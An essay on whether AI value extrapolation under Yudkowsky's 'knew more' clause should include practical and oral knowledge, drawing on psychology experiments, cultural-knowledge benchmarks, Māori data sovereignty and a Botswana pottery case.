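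It also helps to ask whether the order of learning affects the result. If the villagers value the song only as a cure, they will give it up when they find out it doesn't work, whether or not they have already learned to sing it. If the order matters, the facts alone can't explain the loss. But losing the value in either order doesn't show that the facts alone explain it, because a new fact might crowd out a practice, and so erode the value, whenever people learned it.

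### The same facts in a different order

An imaginary wayfinder grew up among people who find their way by wind and snow. She loves travelling this way but has not yet done the long training she needs to do it alone. Her attachment to this way of travelling starts at 9 out of 10 (all figures here are invented). She will learn how accurate satellite navigation is, and she will also do the training.

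| Order of learning | At the start | After the first step | After the second step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts, then training | 9 | 4 | 5 |
| Training, then facts | 9 | 10 | 8 |

Training adds 1 point in either order. Hearing the facts takes away 5 points before she has trained, but only 2 afterwards. If it took away 5 in both cases, she would end at 5 in either order (9 − 5 + 1 = 9 + 1 − 5 = 5). In the earlier notation, K contains the same facts by the end, but the person p who receives them is different.

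She never believed that wind and snow were more accurate than a satellite, so losing the value doesn't correct a false belief. What the facts mean to her depends on whether she hears them before or after training. If she hears them before, she may conclude that there is no longer much point in learning. Once trained, she knows how absorbing it is to cross a plain by the angle of the snowdrifts and, as hunters at Igloolik did, that the direct line on a satellite receiver may cross thin ice, so she sees the satellite as something to use in fog.

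A sceptic could say that the two courses of learning differ, because a wayfinder who trains after losing interest may train half-heartedly and learn less. That is quite likely in real life, but the example assumes that she becomes equally skilled in both cases. A sceptic who thinks that equal skill would always bring equal attachment is making a psychological claim that would need to be tested. The two results might also converge after another ten years on the ice.

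The example doesn't show that 8 is the right answer. Early training may have made her too attached to a skill that took her years to learn, and 5 may be more sensible. But if an AI reported a single figure, that figure would reflect the order in which the AI had presented the facts and the training, as well as her values. A real wayfinder who has dropped to 4 can't unlearn the facts and start with training instead, although an AI could model her learning in both orders.

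### Jams and bank robbers

Psychologists have tested a related question, whether putting things into words can change what people prefer or recognise. In one of the best-known experiments, described in Wilson and Schooler's *Thinking too much* (1991), 49 college students tasted strawberry jams. According to a guide to the experiment from the video journal JoVE, the jams had ranked 1st, 11th, 24th, 32nd and 44th among 45 brands in *Consumer Reports*, based on ratings by seven trained tasters. Students who first analysed why they felt as they did about the jams agreed less with the trained tasters than did students who only rated the jams.

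Wilson and Schooler then compared 243 students' preferences for college courses with expert opinion. Some students analysed their reasons, while others evaluated every attribute of every course. Both groups' choices agreed less with the experts than those of students who did neither. Wilson and Schooler think that looking for reasons can draw people's attention to features that aren't good guides, and that judging many features makes the options seem more alike. The same might happen to the wayfinder if an AI asked her to rate snow and satellites for speed, cost, safety and accuracy. These are easy to list but may have little to do with why she loves the snow.

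Whether the students who gave reasons did worse is debatable, because seven trained tasters are not an authority on which jam a student enjoys. Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993) point out that a change of attitude isn't harmful in itself, and that the new attitude might even be better informed. But in their own experiment, students who thought about their reasons before choosing a poster to take home were less satisfied with it three weeks later than students who had just chosen, which gives some reason for concern.

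Wilson, Lisle and colleagues also say that giving reasons for an attitude is particularly likely to change it when the person knows little about the subject. That fits the invented wayfinder, who is less affected by the facts once she has trained. But a jam taster who knows little about jam is very different from a hunter who can't yet read snow.

Research on "verbal overshadowing" is about memory, not preference. In an experiment published in 1990, Jonathan Schooler and Tonya Engstler-Schooler showed people a video of a staged bank robbery. Those who then wrote a description of the robber were about 25 percentage points less likely to pick him out of a line-up than those who had listed US states and their capitals. A later analysis of many studies found an effect of about 12 points, which may still be too high because small studies with striking results are more likely to be published.

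Alogna, Attaya, Aucoin and colleagues (2014), in *Registered Replication Report*, repeated the experiment in 31 laboratories. Participants watched a 44-second video, spent five minutes either describing the robber or listing countries and capitals, then worked on a crossword for 20 minutes before trying to find him among eight faces. People who had described him were only 4 percentage points less likely to identify him than those who had listed countries and capitals. Before anyone had analysed those results, one laboratory noticed that the instructions put the tasks in a different order from the original experiment. So 22 of the laboratories also ran a version in which the crossword came first and people saw the line-up straight after describing the robber. In that version the difference was 16 percentage points.

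So the effect is real, but it was much smaller when people had 20 minutes between describing the robber and seeing the line-up, which suggests that the interference may fade quickly. The effect weakly supports the format claim, since turning a face into a list of features can make it harder to recognise. But if most of the effect disappears within 20 minutes, it gives us little reason to expect that describing a craft would do lasting harm to a potter's skill.

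Neither set of experiments comes close to testing erosion. The students had no long-held attachment to lose, and they hadn't learned to taste jam from a relative. Most of them were trying to explain a feeling or describe a face rather than learning new facts, and people can get their own reasons wrong. The results are more relevant to an AI that asks people to justify their values and then works from their answers. It would be sensible for such an AI to check whether asking had changed the values. An experiment on erosion would need to teach people a skill over months, give them the same facts either before or after the training, and find out years later what they still cared about.

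### Should a value have to survive the truth?

Many people will feel that a value deserves no protection if learning the truth would destroy it, and for correction this is mostly right. Villagers who sing to cure a fever should learn that it doesn't work, especially if the singing delays a visit to the doctor, and a potter should learn that her glaze is leaching lead into people's food. The exceptions are values like Fred's wish to be free of hate, because he may need time to find a new basis for it after the belief has gone. If an AI asked Fred what he wanted on the day he lost his faith, he might give a different answer from the one he would give ten years later.

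The principle fits the wayfinder less well. If she trains first, her attachment still ends at 8 after she learns every fact about satellites, so the value can survive full knowledge of them. It weakened in the other case because she heard the facts before she trained, and it would be strange to count that against the value.

Other values might weaken whatever order people learn the facts in. Imagine a happily married man who reads an accurate account of every single woman in his city who would suit him. He never believed that his wife was the best possible match, so he has no false belief to correct. But after reading thousands of these accounts, he may pay less attention to his wife and love her less. Few people would call this a fair test of his marriage. Love, like skill, depends partly on what people pay attention to, and learning true facts can draw their attention away as easily as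 learning falsehoods.

Erosion can also be welcome. Another man has always known that slaughterhouses kill animals but rarely thinks about it. After watching a film of one, he no longer enjoys meat. He had no false belief either, and his pleasure depended on not thinking about the killing, so this counts as erosion. Yet he may be glad of the change, and many people would say he now sees something he had been avoiding.

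The two men differ in how each would judge the change if he fully remembered his earlier life. The husband might wish he had never started reading, while the other man might wish he had seen the film sooner. An AI that noted only that true information had weakened a value would treat both men alike.

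## Would an AI trained mainly on text have the missing knowledge?

Yudkowsky wrote the "knew more" clause for an AI to carry out, so the result depends on what the AI knows as well as on what it assumes people would know. An AI that has no idea why potters love their work can hardly predict what an office worker would want after ten years of making pots. Large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, learn mostly from text, although many now also take in pictures and sound. Much practice-based knowledge has never been written down.

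### Stating, performing and predicting

An AI might be able to state facts about pottery, make pots with a robot's hands, or predict what a skilled potter would want. Extrapolation needs the last of these abilities. In the earlier notation, the AI has to work out W(q, K), where q is the person after long practice, and it can do that without making pots.

People often make such predictions about skills they lack. A merchant who has sold clay for thirty years but never used a potter's wheel may know which of his customers would turn down a well-paid job in a mug factory, because he has learned from what potters say, buy and complain about. Having the skill isn't enough to make these predictions either. A robot that threw perfect bowls might be no help in judging whether a potter would give up her weekends to throw them.

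The merchant would do worse if you showed him two bowls and asked which one the potter would keep. He might see no difference. To answer, he needs to be able to judge pots as she does, which he could learn by looking at many pots with potters, without learning to make them.

He would also struggle with a situation that no potter has ever faced. This is the more serious problem, because the clause concerns people who know far more than anyone does now, and his rules of thumb come from potters with ordinary knowledge. An AI that has read every potter's memoir has the same difficulty. It would do better if it understood why potters respond as they do. If they respond that way because of what the work is like, understanding why may require something close to the experience of doing it.

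In a direct test, researchers would ask an AI to predict what each new apprentice in a group will want in five years, then compare its predictions with the teachers' guesses and with what the apprentices say when the time comes. The existing benchmarks described below mostly test whether models can state facts.

### Scores on local knowledge

For *Global PIQA* (2025), more than 350 researchers wrote questions about everyday life in their own languages. One part of the benchmark has the same 103 general questions in 131 language varieties, with four answer choices each. The other has 100 questions written separately for each of 136 varieties, with two answer choices each. About 60% of these concern local foods, customs or other things specific to a culture. Some commercial models averaged over 90% on both parts.

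Some scores were far below the averages. On the general questions, the highest score by any model was 33% in Ekpeye and 37% in Idoma, two Nigerian languages, when guessing would give 25%. In Lingala, spoken in central Africa, the highest score was 92% on the general questions but only 72% on the local ones, where guessing would give 50%. So a model may understand a language well and still know much less about how its speakers live. The local questions may just be harder, though, and with only 100 of them the margin of error is about nine points. The models included GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1, and newer ones may do better.

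The researchers had to drop two of the general questions in Ekpeye because the language has no words for north, south, east and west. Ekpeye speakers presumably navigate without them, but a test built around compass points can't measure how they do it.

*Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?* (Uzor, Lemofouet and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 296 questions from Igbo community sources in Nigeria. One is about how a family interprets a kola nut that breaks into five parts. With four answers to choose from, the open model LLaMA 3.3 70B scored 99.0% when everything was in English and 46.1% when everything was in Igbo. Gemini 2.0 Flash lost about one percentage point, so a large drop isn't inevitable.

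The models also had to explain some of their answers in their own words, and most models showed serious gaps in cultural knowledge even in English. Switching to Igbo mainly made their language worse. The near-perfect English score therefore seems to reflect recognising the right answer among four. When Uzor and colleagues had AI models grade the explanations, the grades matched human ones on the quality of the language but not on whether the cultural content was right. An AI that checked its own extrapolation might also miss errors in cultural content. All eight models are well behind the current best, so the exact scores are out of date, but the difference between choosing an answer and explaining it is a reason to distrust any high score on multiple-choice questions.

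*TALES* (Bhagat, Bhatt and colleagues, 2025) found a similar gap in stories. The researchers asked 108 people from 71 regions of India to check 540 stories that six models had written about communities like theirs, and these reviewers found at least one misrepresentation in 88% of the stories. The researchers then turned the errors into factual questions, and the models answered 76.9% correctly in English and 59.8% in Indian languages. The story and question results aren't directly comparable, because a single error counts against a whole story. Still, like Ryle's weak chess player, the models evidently had many of the facts but failed to use them.

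Asking in the local language may not help. In *Which India Survives Translation?*, Rathore (2026) found that stories prompted in Hindi, Tamil or Bengali were less similar to the traditions' own texts than stories prompted in English. But the study covered only 54 stories and compared them with English translations of those texts, so a story may have scored lower partly because it wasn't in English.

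### Knowledge that exists as speech

*Rethinking Indic AI from a Lens of Cultural Heritage Preservation* (2026) points out that the knowledge of Indigenous communities may be available mostly as speech. If so, an AI's access to that knowledge depends partly on how well the AI understands recorded speech.

Speech recognition has quickly expanded to more languages. *Omnilingual ASR* (Keren, Kozhevnikov and colleagues, 2025) describes a system from Meta that supports more than 1,600 languages, including over 500 that no earlier system had supported. In one comparison covering 1,570 languages, the system got at most one character in ten wrong in 78% of them. It did that well in only 36% of the languages with less than ten hours of transcribed speech to learn from.

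Some of the recordings behind such systems are of people reading aloud, which is easier to transcribe than ordinary talk. The widest collection Keren and colleagues describe covers over 4,000 languages and is mainly religious. *WaxalNet* (Olufemi, Babatunde and colleagues, 2026) instead used recordings of people describing pictures in their own words, in 19 African languages. On these recordings, the large Omnilingual model made about 52 errors for every 100 words. In Lingala it made about 35, compared with 12 when people read sentences aloud, although some of those sentences may have been in its training data.

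Further training of a smaller model on spontaneous speech brought the average down to about 32 errors per 100 words, with results ranging from 11 in Luganda to 69 in Ikposo. More recordings help, but transcripts of some communities' speech remain largely unusable. Even a perfect transcript would have the same limits as any other text.

### Learning what nobody has stated

AI can hold more than explicit knowledge. Text contains patterns that its writers never stated. Most English speakers say "a big red ball" and not "a red big ball", though few could give the rule, and language models learn to do the same from examples. The Omnilingual system first learned regularities in the sound of speech from 4.3 million hours of recordings without transcripts.

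A system can learn things from pictures that even experts haven't noticed. In *Prediction of Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Photographs via Deep Learning* (2018), Ryan Poplin and colleagues at Google trained a network on photographs of the back of the eye, each labelled with the patient's sex. Nobody told the network what to look for, but it learned to tell men's eyes from women's with high accuracy, which eye doctors had not known how to do.

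Robots can learn physical skills in a similar way. In *Learning Fine-Grained Bimanual Manipulation with Low-Cost Hardware* (2023), Tony Zhao and colleagues had a person guide two robot arms through tasks such as slotting a battery into place. After about ten minutes of demonstrations, the arms could do some of these tasks by themselves 80–90% of the time. Meta's *V-JEPA 2* (2025) learned from more than a million hours of internet video and then less than 62 hours of robot video. It could then control robot arms to pick up and place objects in laboratories that weren't in its training data.

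These systems answer part of the question that Collins's account left open, by showing that a machine can acquire some of what he called somatic tacit knowledge without anyone putting it into words. What he called collective tacit knowledge is harder to capture from recordings, which soon go out of date. Slotting in a battery also has an obvious test of success, while making a tasteful pot does not.

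For extrapolation, the most useful part of a potter's video might be the clues to what she wants, rather than her technique. The film may show which bowls she squashes back into a lump and which one she turns round twice before putting it on the shelf. She might never have mentioned these things in an interview.

So the format claim doesn't have to be true with current technology. An AI could learn from practice that nobody had put into statements. But its designers might still prefer statements, because people can read and dispute them. If an AI concluded that a village would want to give up its river, the villagers could challenge a list of reasons much more easily than patterns spread across billions of numbers inside a network.

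### Can written help give a person a skill?

Knowing how to do something and teaching it to a beginner are different abilities. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested how much AI models help novices with laboratory work. The study randomly assigned 153 novices to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the leading models of mid-2025. Both groups worked in a real laboratory for eight weeks without human guidance.

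In the group with AI, 5.2% completed the core set of tasks, compared with 6.6% of the others, but the difference was not statistically significant. So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. A later analysis that pooled all the tasks suggested a modest improvement but was also consistent with no improvement.

The result fits the view that advice alone doesn't quickly produce hands-on skill, and the models of the time did much better on written biology tests than this result might suggest. But the trial didn't compare reading with watching, since both groups could use online video. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, but this is only mild evidence for the value of demonstration, because people can misjudge what helped them. The trial also measured what novices could do with the models' help. A system that teaches a skill badly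 might still predict well what skilled people want.

### The charge against alignment research

Alignment research tries to make AI systems follow human values or intentions. In *Decolonial AI Alignment*, Varshney (2023) argued early on that its methods leave out "excluded knowledges", ways of knowing that colonial powers suppressed or dismissed. Varshney's main example is Hindu moral thought, which often teaches through stories. Someone facing a conflict between a father and a son may look for a similar conflict in an epic instead of applying a general rule. Varshney argues that companies start from explicit instructions about good behaviour. Models that can handle pictures and video don't solve this, according to Varshney, because the problem is treating morality as a set of commands.

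This is a sharper version of the format claim because it concerns the form in which an AI learns about values. It may underrate what models learn before anyone gives them instructions, since their training text includes epics and arguments about them. Alignment also commonly relies on people comparing two answers and picking the better one, which can convey judgements they couldn't put into words. Varshney would reply that companies first tell these people what to look for. Varshney also acknowledges criticism that such accounts of Hinduism idealise a tradition that has included caste oppression, so drawing on excluded knowledge still means deciding which parts to follow.

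For *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) read 94 alignment papers from 2016 to 2024. They found that 79% neither defined nor described values, and 82% used preferences as a substitute. Only 3% gave what they call a "thick" account, one that places values in the lives of the people who hold them.

The first finding is striking in papers about value alignment. The second is partly a result of the sample, because Smart and colleagues chose papers that cited at least one of four influential works on learning from human preferences. The 3% is less reliable still, because pairs of readers agreed on whether a paper was thick or thin only 52.8% of the time. Even so, preferences between chatbot answers are a poor guide to a potter's values, because she may prefer the clearer of two paragraphs about glazing without revealing why she glazes.

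The idea of thickness comes from Ryle, who noted that a wink and a twitch can be the same movement of the eyelid. (It is separate from Williams's thick ethical concepts.) Schmer-Galunder (2026), in *Culture in the Code*, applies it to AI using the anthropologist Clifford Geertz's account of cockfights in Bali. Men there bet a large share of a year's income, at even odds, on a visibly weaker bird. Judged by their bets alone, they were very bad gamblers. Geertz thought they were supporting their allies and saving face. Schmer-Galunder concludes that values arise through social practice, so AI developers can't simply extract them from behaviour.

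The cockfight example is a good argument against inferring values from bets, but a poor one against learning them from text. A language model can read the essay in which Geertz explained the betting, and a model trained only on records of the bets would probably understand it less well. The difficulty is with practices that nobody has explained in writing. Schmer-Galunder also warns that optimising for measured values could destroy the practices that give those values meaning. This resembles the erosion claim, but the main example is German foresters who ruined the soil by planting timber trees in rows. It illustrates the danger but doesn't show that AI has caused such harm.

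### Who controls the recordings

If AI systems lack practical and oral knowledge, the obvious remedy is to collect more of it. Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand, has done this on its own terms. Indigenous Business Review's *Teaching the machines to speak* describes how the broadcaster digitised its archive of songs, speeches and interviews with native speakers. Transcribing the recordings by hand was slow and expensive, so it worked with a local technology company to build a tool that transcribes Māori speech automatically.

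According to The Spinoff's *Reclaiming the future*, Te Hiku builds its models only from material that people have contributed with full consent, and contributors keep ownership of their recordings. The archive includes around 1,000 hours of Māori speech. A licence named after *kaitiakitanga*, or guardianship, forbids using the tools for discrimination or surveillance. The licence for Te Hiku's speech software also forbids using the software to build collections of Māori language. *Sovereignty for Under Resourced Languages*, a Te Hiku presentation (Mahelona, 2022), adds that the licence is meant to build Māori people's capabilities and return benefits to the community the data came from.

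Meta took a more open approach with Omnilingual, paying speakers through local organisations but releasing the models for anyone to use. Communities can also extend the system themselves. Given ten transcribed examples, the system got about 14% of characters wrong in languages it had never been trained on, compared with 26% for the best version without examples. This approach gives a small community a useful tool, but much less say over what outsiders do with the results.

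A licence can't settle every question of ownership. A Māori interviewee in The Spinoff objects to the idea that an individual can own data, because information about a family or tribe belongs to many people. *Te Reo Irirangi o Te Hiku o Te Ika*, an article about the broadcaster, presents Māori self-determination as a way of life rather than a set of legal clauses. On that view, an outside developer could obey every term of the licence and still treat the recordings badly.

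Such rules also mean that an AI may lack some knowledge because people decided to keep it from outsiders, as with the religious secrets in Mountford's book. An AI built without Te Hiku's recordings might understand Māori speakers less well when trying to work out what they would want. But if its developers took the recordings anyway, they would be overriding a wish those speakers had already stated.

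## Can the clause be widened to include knowledge gained by practice?

The clause may not need widening, because the 2004 proposal already leaves room for practice. When a reader asked how an AI could tell what people would think if they knew more, Yudkowsky answered that it would try to approximate the result of several changes to a person's mind. These were inserting new knowledge, having the person think for a year, and "growing up for fifty years", which is long enough to master a craft.

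Two other parts of the formula help to widen the clause. "Extrapolated as we wish that extrapolated" means that the AI first works out which of his desires Fred would want it to consider, and then works out what he wants. "Interpreted as we wish that interpreted" allows the procedure to rewrite or replace itself. Yudkowsky therefore thinks that the programmers need only a satisfactory first version. If people would want an extrapolation that includes skill, the first version should discover this and replace itself with a better one.

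This is a good answer to anyone who thinks the proposal rules out practical knowledge. But in Yudkowsky's answer the AI inserts the knowledge first and the person learns by living afterwards, so she would have all the facts before she ever touched clay. That order could matter, as it did for the invented wayfinder, whose attachment ended lower if she heard the facts first. Yudkowsky may not have meant his list to set an order, though, since he was only describing the kind of result he wanted to approximate.

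### Who judges the first version?

Another reader suggested that a few unusually wise people might have better wishes than everyone else. Yudkowsky replied that an AI can learn what "wiser" means only from people's own judgement of wisdom, and that the order of the questions matters. The AI can first ask what definition of wisdom you would choose "if you knew more, thought faster". It can't start by asking what definition you would choose if you were wiser, because that question relies on the word it is supposed to define. Once it has a first definition, it can ask your wiser self for a better one, and repeat this until the answers stop changing.

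So "knew more" comes before wisdom, and whoever interprets it for the first round influences who does the judging in every later round. Let R₀ be the programmers' rule for what counts as knowing more. Applying R₀ to a person produces p₁, who would choose a rule R₁, which produces p₂, and so on. The process settles when a rule produces someone who would choose the same rule again.

More than one rule might pass that test, because each would look right to the person it produced. If R₀ admits only statements, a young woman who has read everything might decide that ten years of learning pottery would be a waste, and choose a rule that again leaves them out. If R₀ had included those ten years, she might have chosen a rule that keeps them.

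Yudkowsky thought that different starting definitions might lead to different stable results or might converge. He was content with either, provided that people ended up with a good place to live. A potter might be less content if her craft survived under one result and vanished under another.

Value extrapolation that starts with only facts won't necessarily go wrong. A well-informed person would know that potters often value their work for reasons she can't yet appreciate, and she might ask to learn pottery. But starting with facts risks bias, and the size of that risk depends on how often people who have only read about a practice would choose to try it.

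The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has argued that different idealised versions of one person can disagree, and that nothing settles which of them has authority. In one of his examples, you think of yourself as an altruist, but a certain novel would turn you into an egoist, even though it contains no falsehoods or errors of logic. You could call the change brainwashing or a truer view of life, and the version of you who had read the novel would call it a truer view.

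Carlsmith considers three ways to choose between such versions. You can't choose by the facts alone, because they don't determine how much weight to give to a simple principle or a strong intuition. You might choose by your present attitudes, but they may conflict, and you could be mistaken about which kind of reflection to trust. You can't choose by your idealised attitudes until you have decided how to idealise them. An idealised self's approval of the process that produced it also means little, since a successfully brainwashed person may approve of the brainwashing.

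Carlsmith concludes that you have to decide for yourself which of these possible selves to listen to, and that they are best treated as advisers. This counts equally against putting the trained potter or the well-read one in charge. But he also allows that nearly all your plausible idealised selves may agree on some things, such as that you shouldn't spend your life eating bricks. An AI might be able to act on such agreement.

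### The potters of Kgatleng

The pottery tradition of Kgatleng, a district in south-eastern Botswana, is a test case for possible repairs to the clause. According to Daily News' *Expo highlights Intangible Cultural Heritage value* (2023), only two master potters remained there, and the older was 105. Thebe (2016), in *'Our Past, Our Present, and, Most Importantly of All, Our Future'*, studied 41 potters across the wider region and concluded that the craft is changing rather than dying. Most of them collect clay from places their relatives or teachers used, and some choose it partly by eating small pellets of it. But many people who know how to make pots have stopped because they prefer shop-bought plastic and metal containers.

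Guardian Sun's *Earthenware pottery making at risk of extinction* (2018) describes a project in which master potters spent a year teaching 17 young people. They taught the taboos of pottery as well as the skill. One of them, Sarah Otukile, said that house plots had spread over the places where potters collect the weathered sandstone they use along with clay.

Imagine a master potter in Kgatleng called Mpho. Her granddaughter Lesedi sells telephones in the capital and has never made a pot. An AI has to work out whether Lesedi would want to become a potter, and whether the community would want to stop people building on the sandstone. (The two women are invented, but their surroundings are real.)

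### Adding skills and acquaintance to K

The most direct repair replaces K with a triple (F, S, A), where F contains facts, S contains skills, and A contains acquaintance with people, places and things. The AI would then work out W(p, F, S, A). For Lesedi, F might include the price of a plastic bucket, S the ability to build a pot by hand, and A acquaintance with her grandmother's yard and the hill where potters dig.

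This makes omissions easy to see. If the designers had thousands of entries under F for Kgatleng and none under S, they would know something was missing. This approach also keeps the facts that potters lack. Thebe found that potters' favourite material for strengthening clay was asbestos, and that nobody had warned them about its dangers. However skilled Mpho is, she needs to know that asbestos is dangerous.

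But an AI can't add skills to a person the way it adds facts. A comment under a forum post co-written by crazy88 explains how adding facts could work. The AI builds a model of how someone makes decisions and separates their basic goals from their beliefs about the world. It then replaces those beliefs with its own, more accurate ones and runs the model again. This works for Fred and his diamond. But the AI can't train Lesedi's hands by replacing a belief, so adding S means changing p.

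It is also unclear how much S and A should include. F could in principle contain every truth, because all truths are compatible with one another. But nobody could be trained first by every teacher, or know every village as only someone who grew up there can. The designers would have to choose, and because the triple includes no method for choosing, it works better as a list of what to look for than as a procedure.

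### Simulating an apprenticeship

An AI could instead model Lesedi spending ten years with Mpho, and then work out what the trained Lesedi would want. In the earlier notation, it would compute W(q, K) as well as W(p, K). This is the only repair that directly addresses values people can't understand without practice.

The AI would have to model the learning as well as the finished skill. Otukile said her trainees had expected pottery to be simple and then found that the practical part required total commitment. If the modelled Lesedi acquired ten years of skill in an instant, she would know how to make a pot but not how much commitment it takes to learn.

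Some modelled apprentices would want to quit. Suppose the AI models 100 versions of Lesedi, and 70 leave within two years. Asking only the 30 who remain would introduce the same bias as surveying only working potters. If the AI made all 100 stay, it would learn how ten compulsory years affect someone, which is a different question. It should let them leave and ask everyone, including those who left.

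The choice of teacher matters too. Thebe (2017), in *Ethnoarchaeology of Pottery*, found that how potters shaped their pots depended more on who had taught them than on their ethnic group or where they lived. An AI that modelled only one teacher might mistake her influence for the effect of practising pottery. Modelling several teachers would be better, but the AI could model them only as well as it knew them, and there may be few recordings of two elderly women.

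Another difficulty, which Yudkowsky discusses, is that a sufficiently detailed simulation of a person might itself be a person. If so, somebody would really have lived through the ten simulated years of boredom and sore hands. He thinks an AI could often predict people's wishes without simulating them in such detail, but worries that a ban on conscious simulations might "create systematic biases".

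In Lesedi's case the bias would probably favour facts. Predicting how she would react to a report on pottery seems much easier than predicting how ten years of making pots would change her. An AI that had to stop short of a conscious simulation might therefore predict the first well and the second badly. It could partly make up for this by asking real potters how their wishes had changed.

### A hill, some neighbours and more than one life

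An apprentice also needs materials and people who want her pots. Potters in south-eastern Botswana used to seal pots after firing by smearing them with porridge or plant substances. Thebe reports that they have stopped because most pots are now made as ornaments or for tourists. Lesedi would have a reason to learn sealing only if the AI also modelled neighbours who kept water or beer in her pots.

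The AI would also have to decide whether to model Kgatleng as it is now or as it used to be. If it modelled the present, Lesedi might give up pottery because there are houses on the sandstone, which would be little evidence of whether the craft suits her. If it modelled the past, she might come to love a life that nobody can now lead. Modelling both would separate the effect of the craft from the effect of the shortage, and the community would need to know the difference before deciding whether to allow more houses.

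A practice that depends on a group can fail if the AI models the group's members separately. Potters often collect clay together because transport is expensive. Suppose five young women would each take up pottery if the other four did, but not otherwise. The AI would get five refusals if it modelled each woman alone, but all five might agree if it modelled them together. Yudkowsky's phrase "grown up farther together" supports modelling them together, and he says the AI should not extrapolate what people would become if they made their decisions alone.

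One person also can't try everything. Fifty years might be enough to become a potter and then a nurse, but not to grow up in both Mpho's household and a strict Christian one that rejects her taboos. Murphy (1999) quotes Sobel's remark that the limits which full information removes "play a fundamental role in shaping our capacity to value". Mpho's patience with a slow pot may depend partly on growing up where people needed one. If so, giving her what Rosati calls a "bird's-eye perspective" might take away what the AI was trying to consult.

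The forum post by crazy88 suggests a parliament, an idea from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. The AI would model several versions of Lesedi who had developed along different paths, and let them vote and trade. No version would have to remember all the other lives, which avoids the problem Sobel found with a single adviser. But no version could compare her own life with all the others from experience, and the result would depend on which versions the AI chose.

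Rare crafts would do badly in a simple vote. If Lesedi made pots in only one of nine plausible futures, the potter would have one vote in nine, even on whether pottery was worth learning. Trading votes would help her somewhat. She might support the nurse's choice of where to live in return for the nurse's vote to protect the sandstone. This seems fairer than letting the potter overrule the other eight because she alone understands clay.

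### Comparing different orders of learning

If nobody knows which order of learning is right, the AI could try several and act only where the results agree. Yudkowsky proposes something similar for when humanity's extrapolated wishes don't agree. The AI may try a second order of evaluation, and if that doesn't produce agreement either, it should conclude that humanity doesn't want anything in the relevant sense. He would not let it try every order, because he wants to keep the search small and thinks it dangerous to look through many solutions for one that suits the programmers.

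His version would not be enough to protect practical knowledge. He was concerned with the order of steps in the calculation, which need not be the order in which a person learns things. The AI would also try the second order only if the first had failed. If learning the facts first gave a clear answer against pottery, the AI would never try putting training first.

The repair is to run all the chosen orders of learning from the start. The AI acts on a wish only if the person has it under every chosen order, and treats the rest as spread. It could not run every possible order, since even ten things to learn can come in 10! = 3,628,800 orders. It could run a varied sample and keep every result, so that nobody could pick a favourite.

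Suppose Lesedi wants to protect the sandstone whichever comes first, but wants to leave her job only if the training comes first. The AI could count her as in favour of protecting the sandstone and leave the decision about her job to her. This fits Yudkowsky's view that an AI should keep options open where people's future wishes are unpredictable. It also fits Carlsmith's point about advisers, because agreement among Lesedi's possible selves gives her a reason to listen to them without giving any one of them authority.

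The repair works less well if the results disagree about the sandstone. While the AI waits, people go on building, and a potter aged 105 may die before anyone has learned what she knows. Doing nothing would then favour the facts-first answer. Yudkowsky thought the first version of the procedure should not begin with irreversible steps, which suggests protecting the site while the matter is open. But protection would leave families who need houses worse off, so the AI could not simply treat it as the neutral choice.

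Agreement between different orders of learning can also mislead, because the method removes only the bias that comes from the order. A hundred orders that all rely on the same poor recordings of Mpho will share the same mistakes.

### Letting the community decide what people learn

In all these repairs, the AI's designers decide what the modelled people learn. They could instead let the community decide what each person should learn, from whom, and what she should not be told. K would then differ from person to person. A Pitjantjatjara woman's K, for example, could leave out what only initiated men may know.

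Kgatleng already has bodies that could do this. The *kgosi*, or chief, chairs the district's heritage committee, and the District Commissioner assists. Guardian Sun also reports that the potters agreed to form their own membership association.

The community has some experience deciding what to show outsiders. Mmegi's *Your Reporter Got It Wrong* explains that a task force invited only a few people to an event about the Bojale Drum because the traditions associated with the drum are sacred. When an uninvited reporter came to the museum, task force members directed her to the pottery instead. They could similarly tell an AI about the pottery but not the drum.

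The AI would then know less about why the drum matters. It could ask the people who know why it matters what they want done about it, accept their answer without the reasons, and record its remaining uncertainty as spread. It would also find less agreement, since people who know different things may keep disagreeing for that reason alone. These drawbacks seem acceptable for a drum.

It does not in the case of asbestos. If a committee kept the danger out of everyone's K because it feared losing customers, Lesedi might choose to become a potter without knowing that the dust could kill her. Communities could have wide control over what modelled people learn as long as nobody could hide a danger from the person it threatens. But someone outside the committee would have to enforce that exception, and would need to see enough of what the committee was withholding to enforce it.

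Deciding who speaks for the community is also hard. Traditionally, pregnant or menstruating women, recent widows and anyone who had had sex the day before were not allowed to collect clay. Thebe reports that most potters in the south-east, especially young ones, are increasingly giving up such beliefs, partly because many are now Christians and run businesses. Communities in the Tswapong hills still keep most of them. A committee of elders might include the taboos in every modelled apprenticeship, while an association of younger potters might leave them out.

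Yudkowsky objects to programmers writing their own standard of wisdom into an AI and having it choose leaders by that standard. He calls this "taking over the world by proxy". Designers who decided that the chief's committee spoke for Kgatleng would be doing something similar on a smaller scale. They could limit the harm by also modelling people who had left the craft or the district, and by letting each person refuse the apprenticeship the community chose for her.

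Refusal doesn't solve everything, because a tradition may need more people than would freely choose it. If too few young women wanted to learn, the craft would end though nobody wanted it to. The community might fairly ask the AI to make pottery easier to take up, for example by protecting the sandstone. It would be harder to justify continuing to model Lesedi as a potter until she agreed.

### Do values come in with the skills?

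The taboos show how easily a value can be mistaken for knowledge and included in K. According to Guardian Sun, the trainees in Kgatleng did not always follow instructions about the taboos, and in some cases they failed to collect enough material as a result, because the ancestral spirits felt dishonoured. If that is a claim about why trips fail, it belongs in F only if it is true, and someone could test it by comparing trips on which trainees kept the taboos with trips on which they didn't. If keeping the taboos is a way of respecting the dead, it is a value and belongs to p.

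The taboos might also be part of the skill, since Mpho teaches the two together. But potters who have given up the taboos still make pots, which is good evidence that the skill doesn't depend on them. An apprentice who is taught that a widow must not collect clay learns an opinion about widows along with the craft. Widening K therefore raises the problem that Brandt avoided by excluding a teacher's influence.

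Sorting the lessons would help. The AI could put in F only what the evidence supports, and in S only what an apprentice needs to make good pots. It would treat the rest as her teacher's opinions, which she could accept or reject. Some lessons would still be hard to sort. Thebe reports that people regard plain pots as "pure", and that traditional doctors use them for medicine. Someone who learns to tell which pot is fit for a doctor may be learning to notice something and to care about it at the same time.

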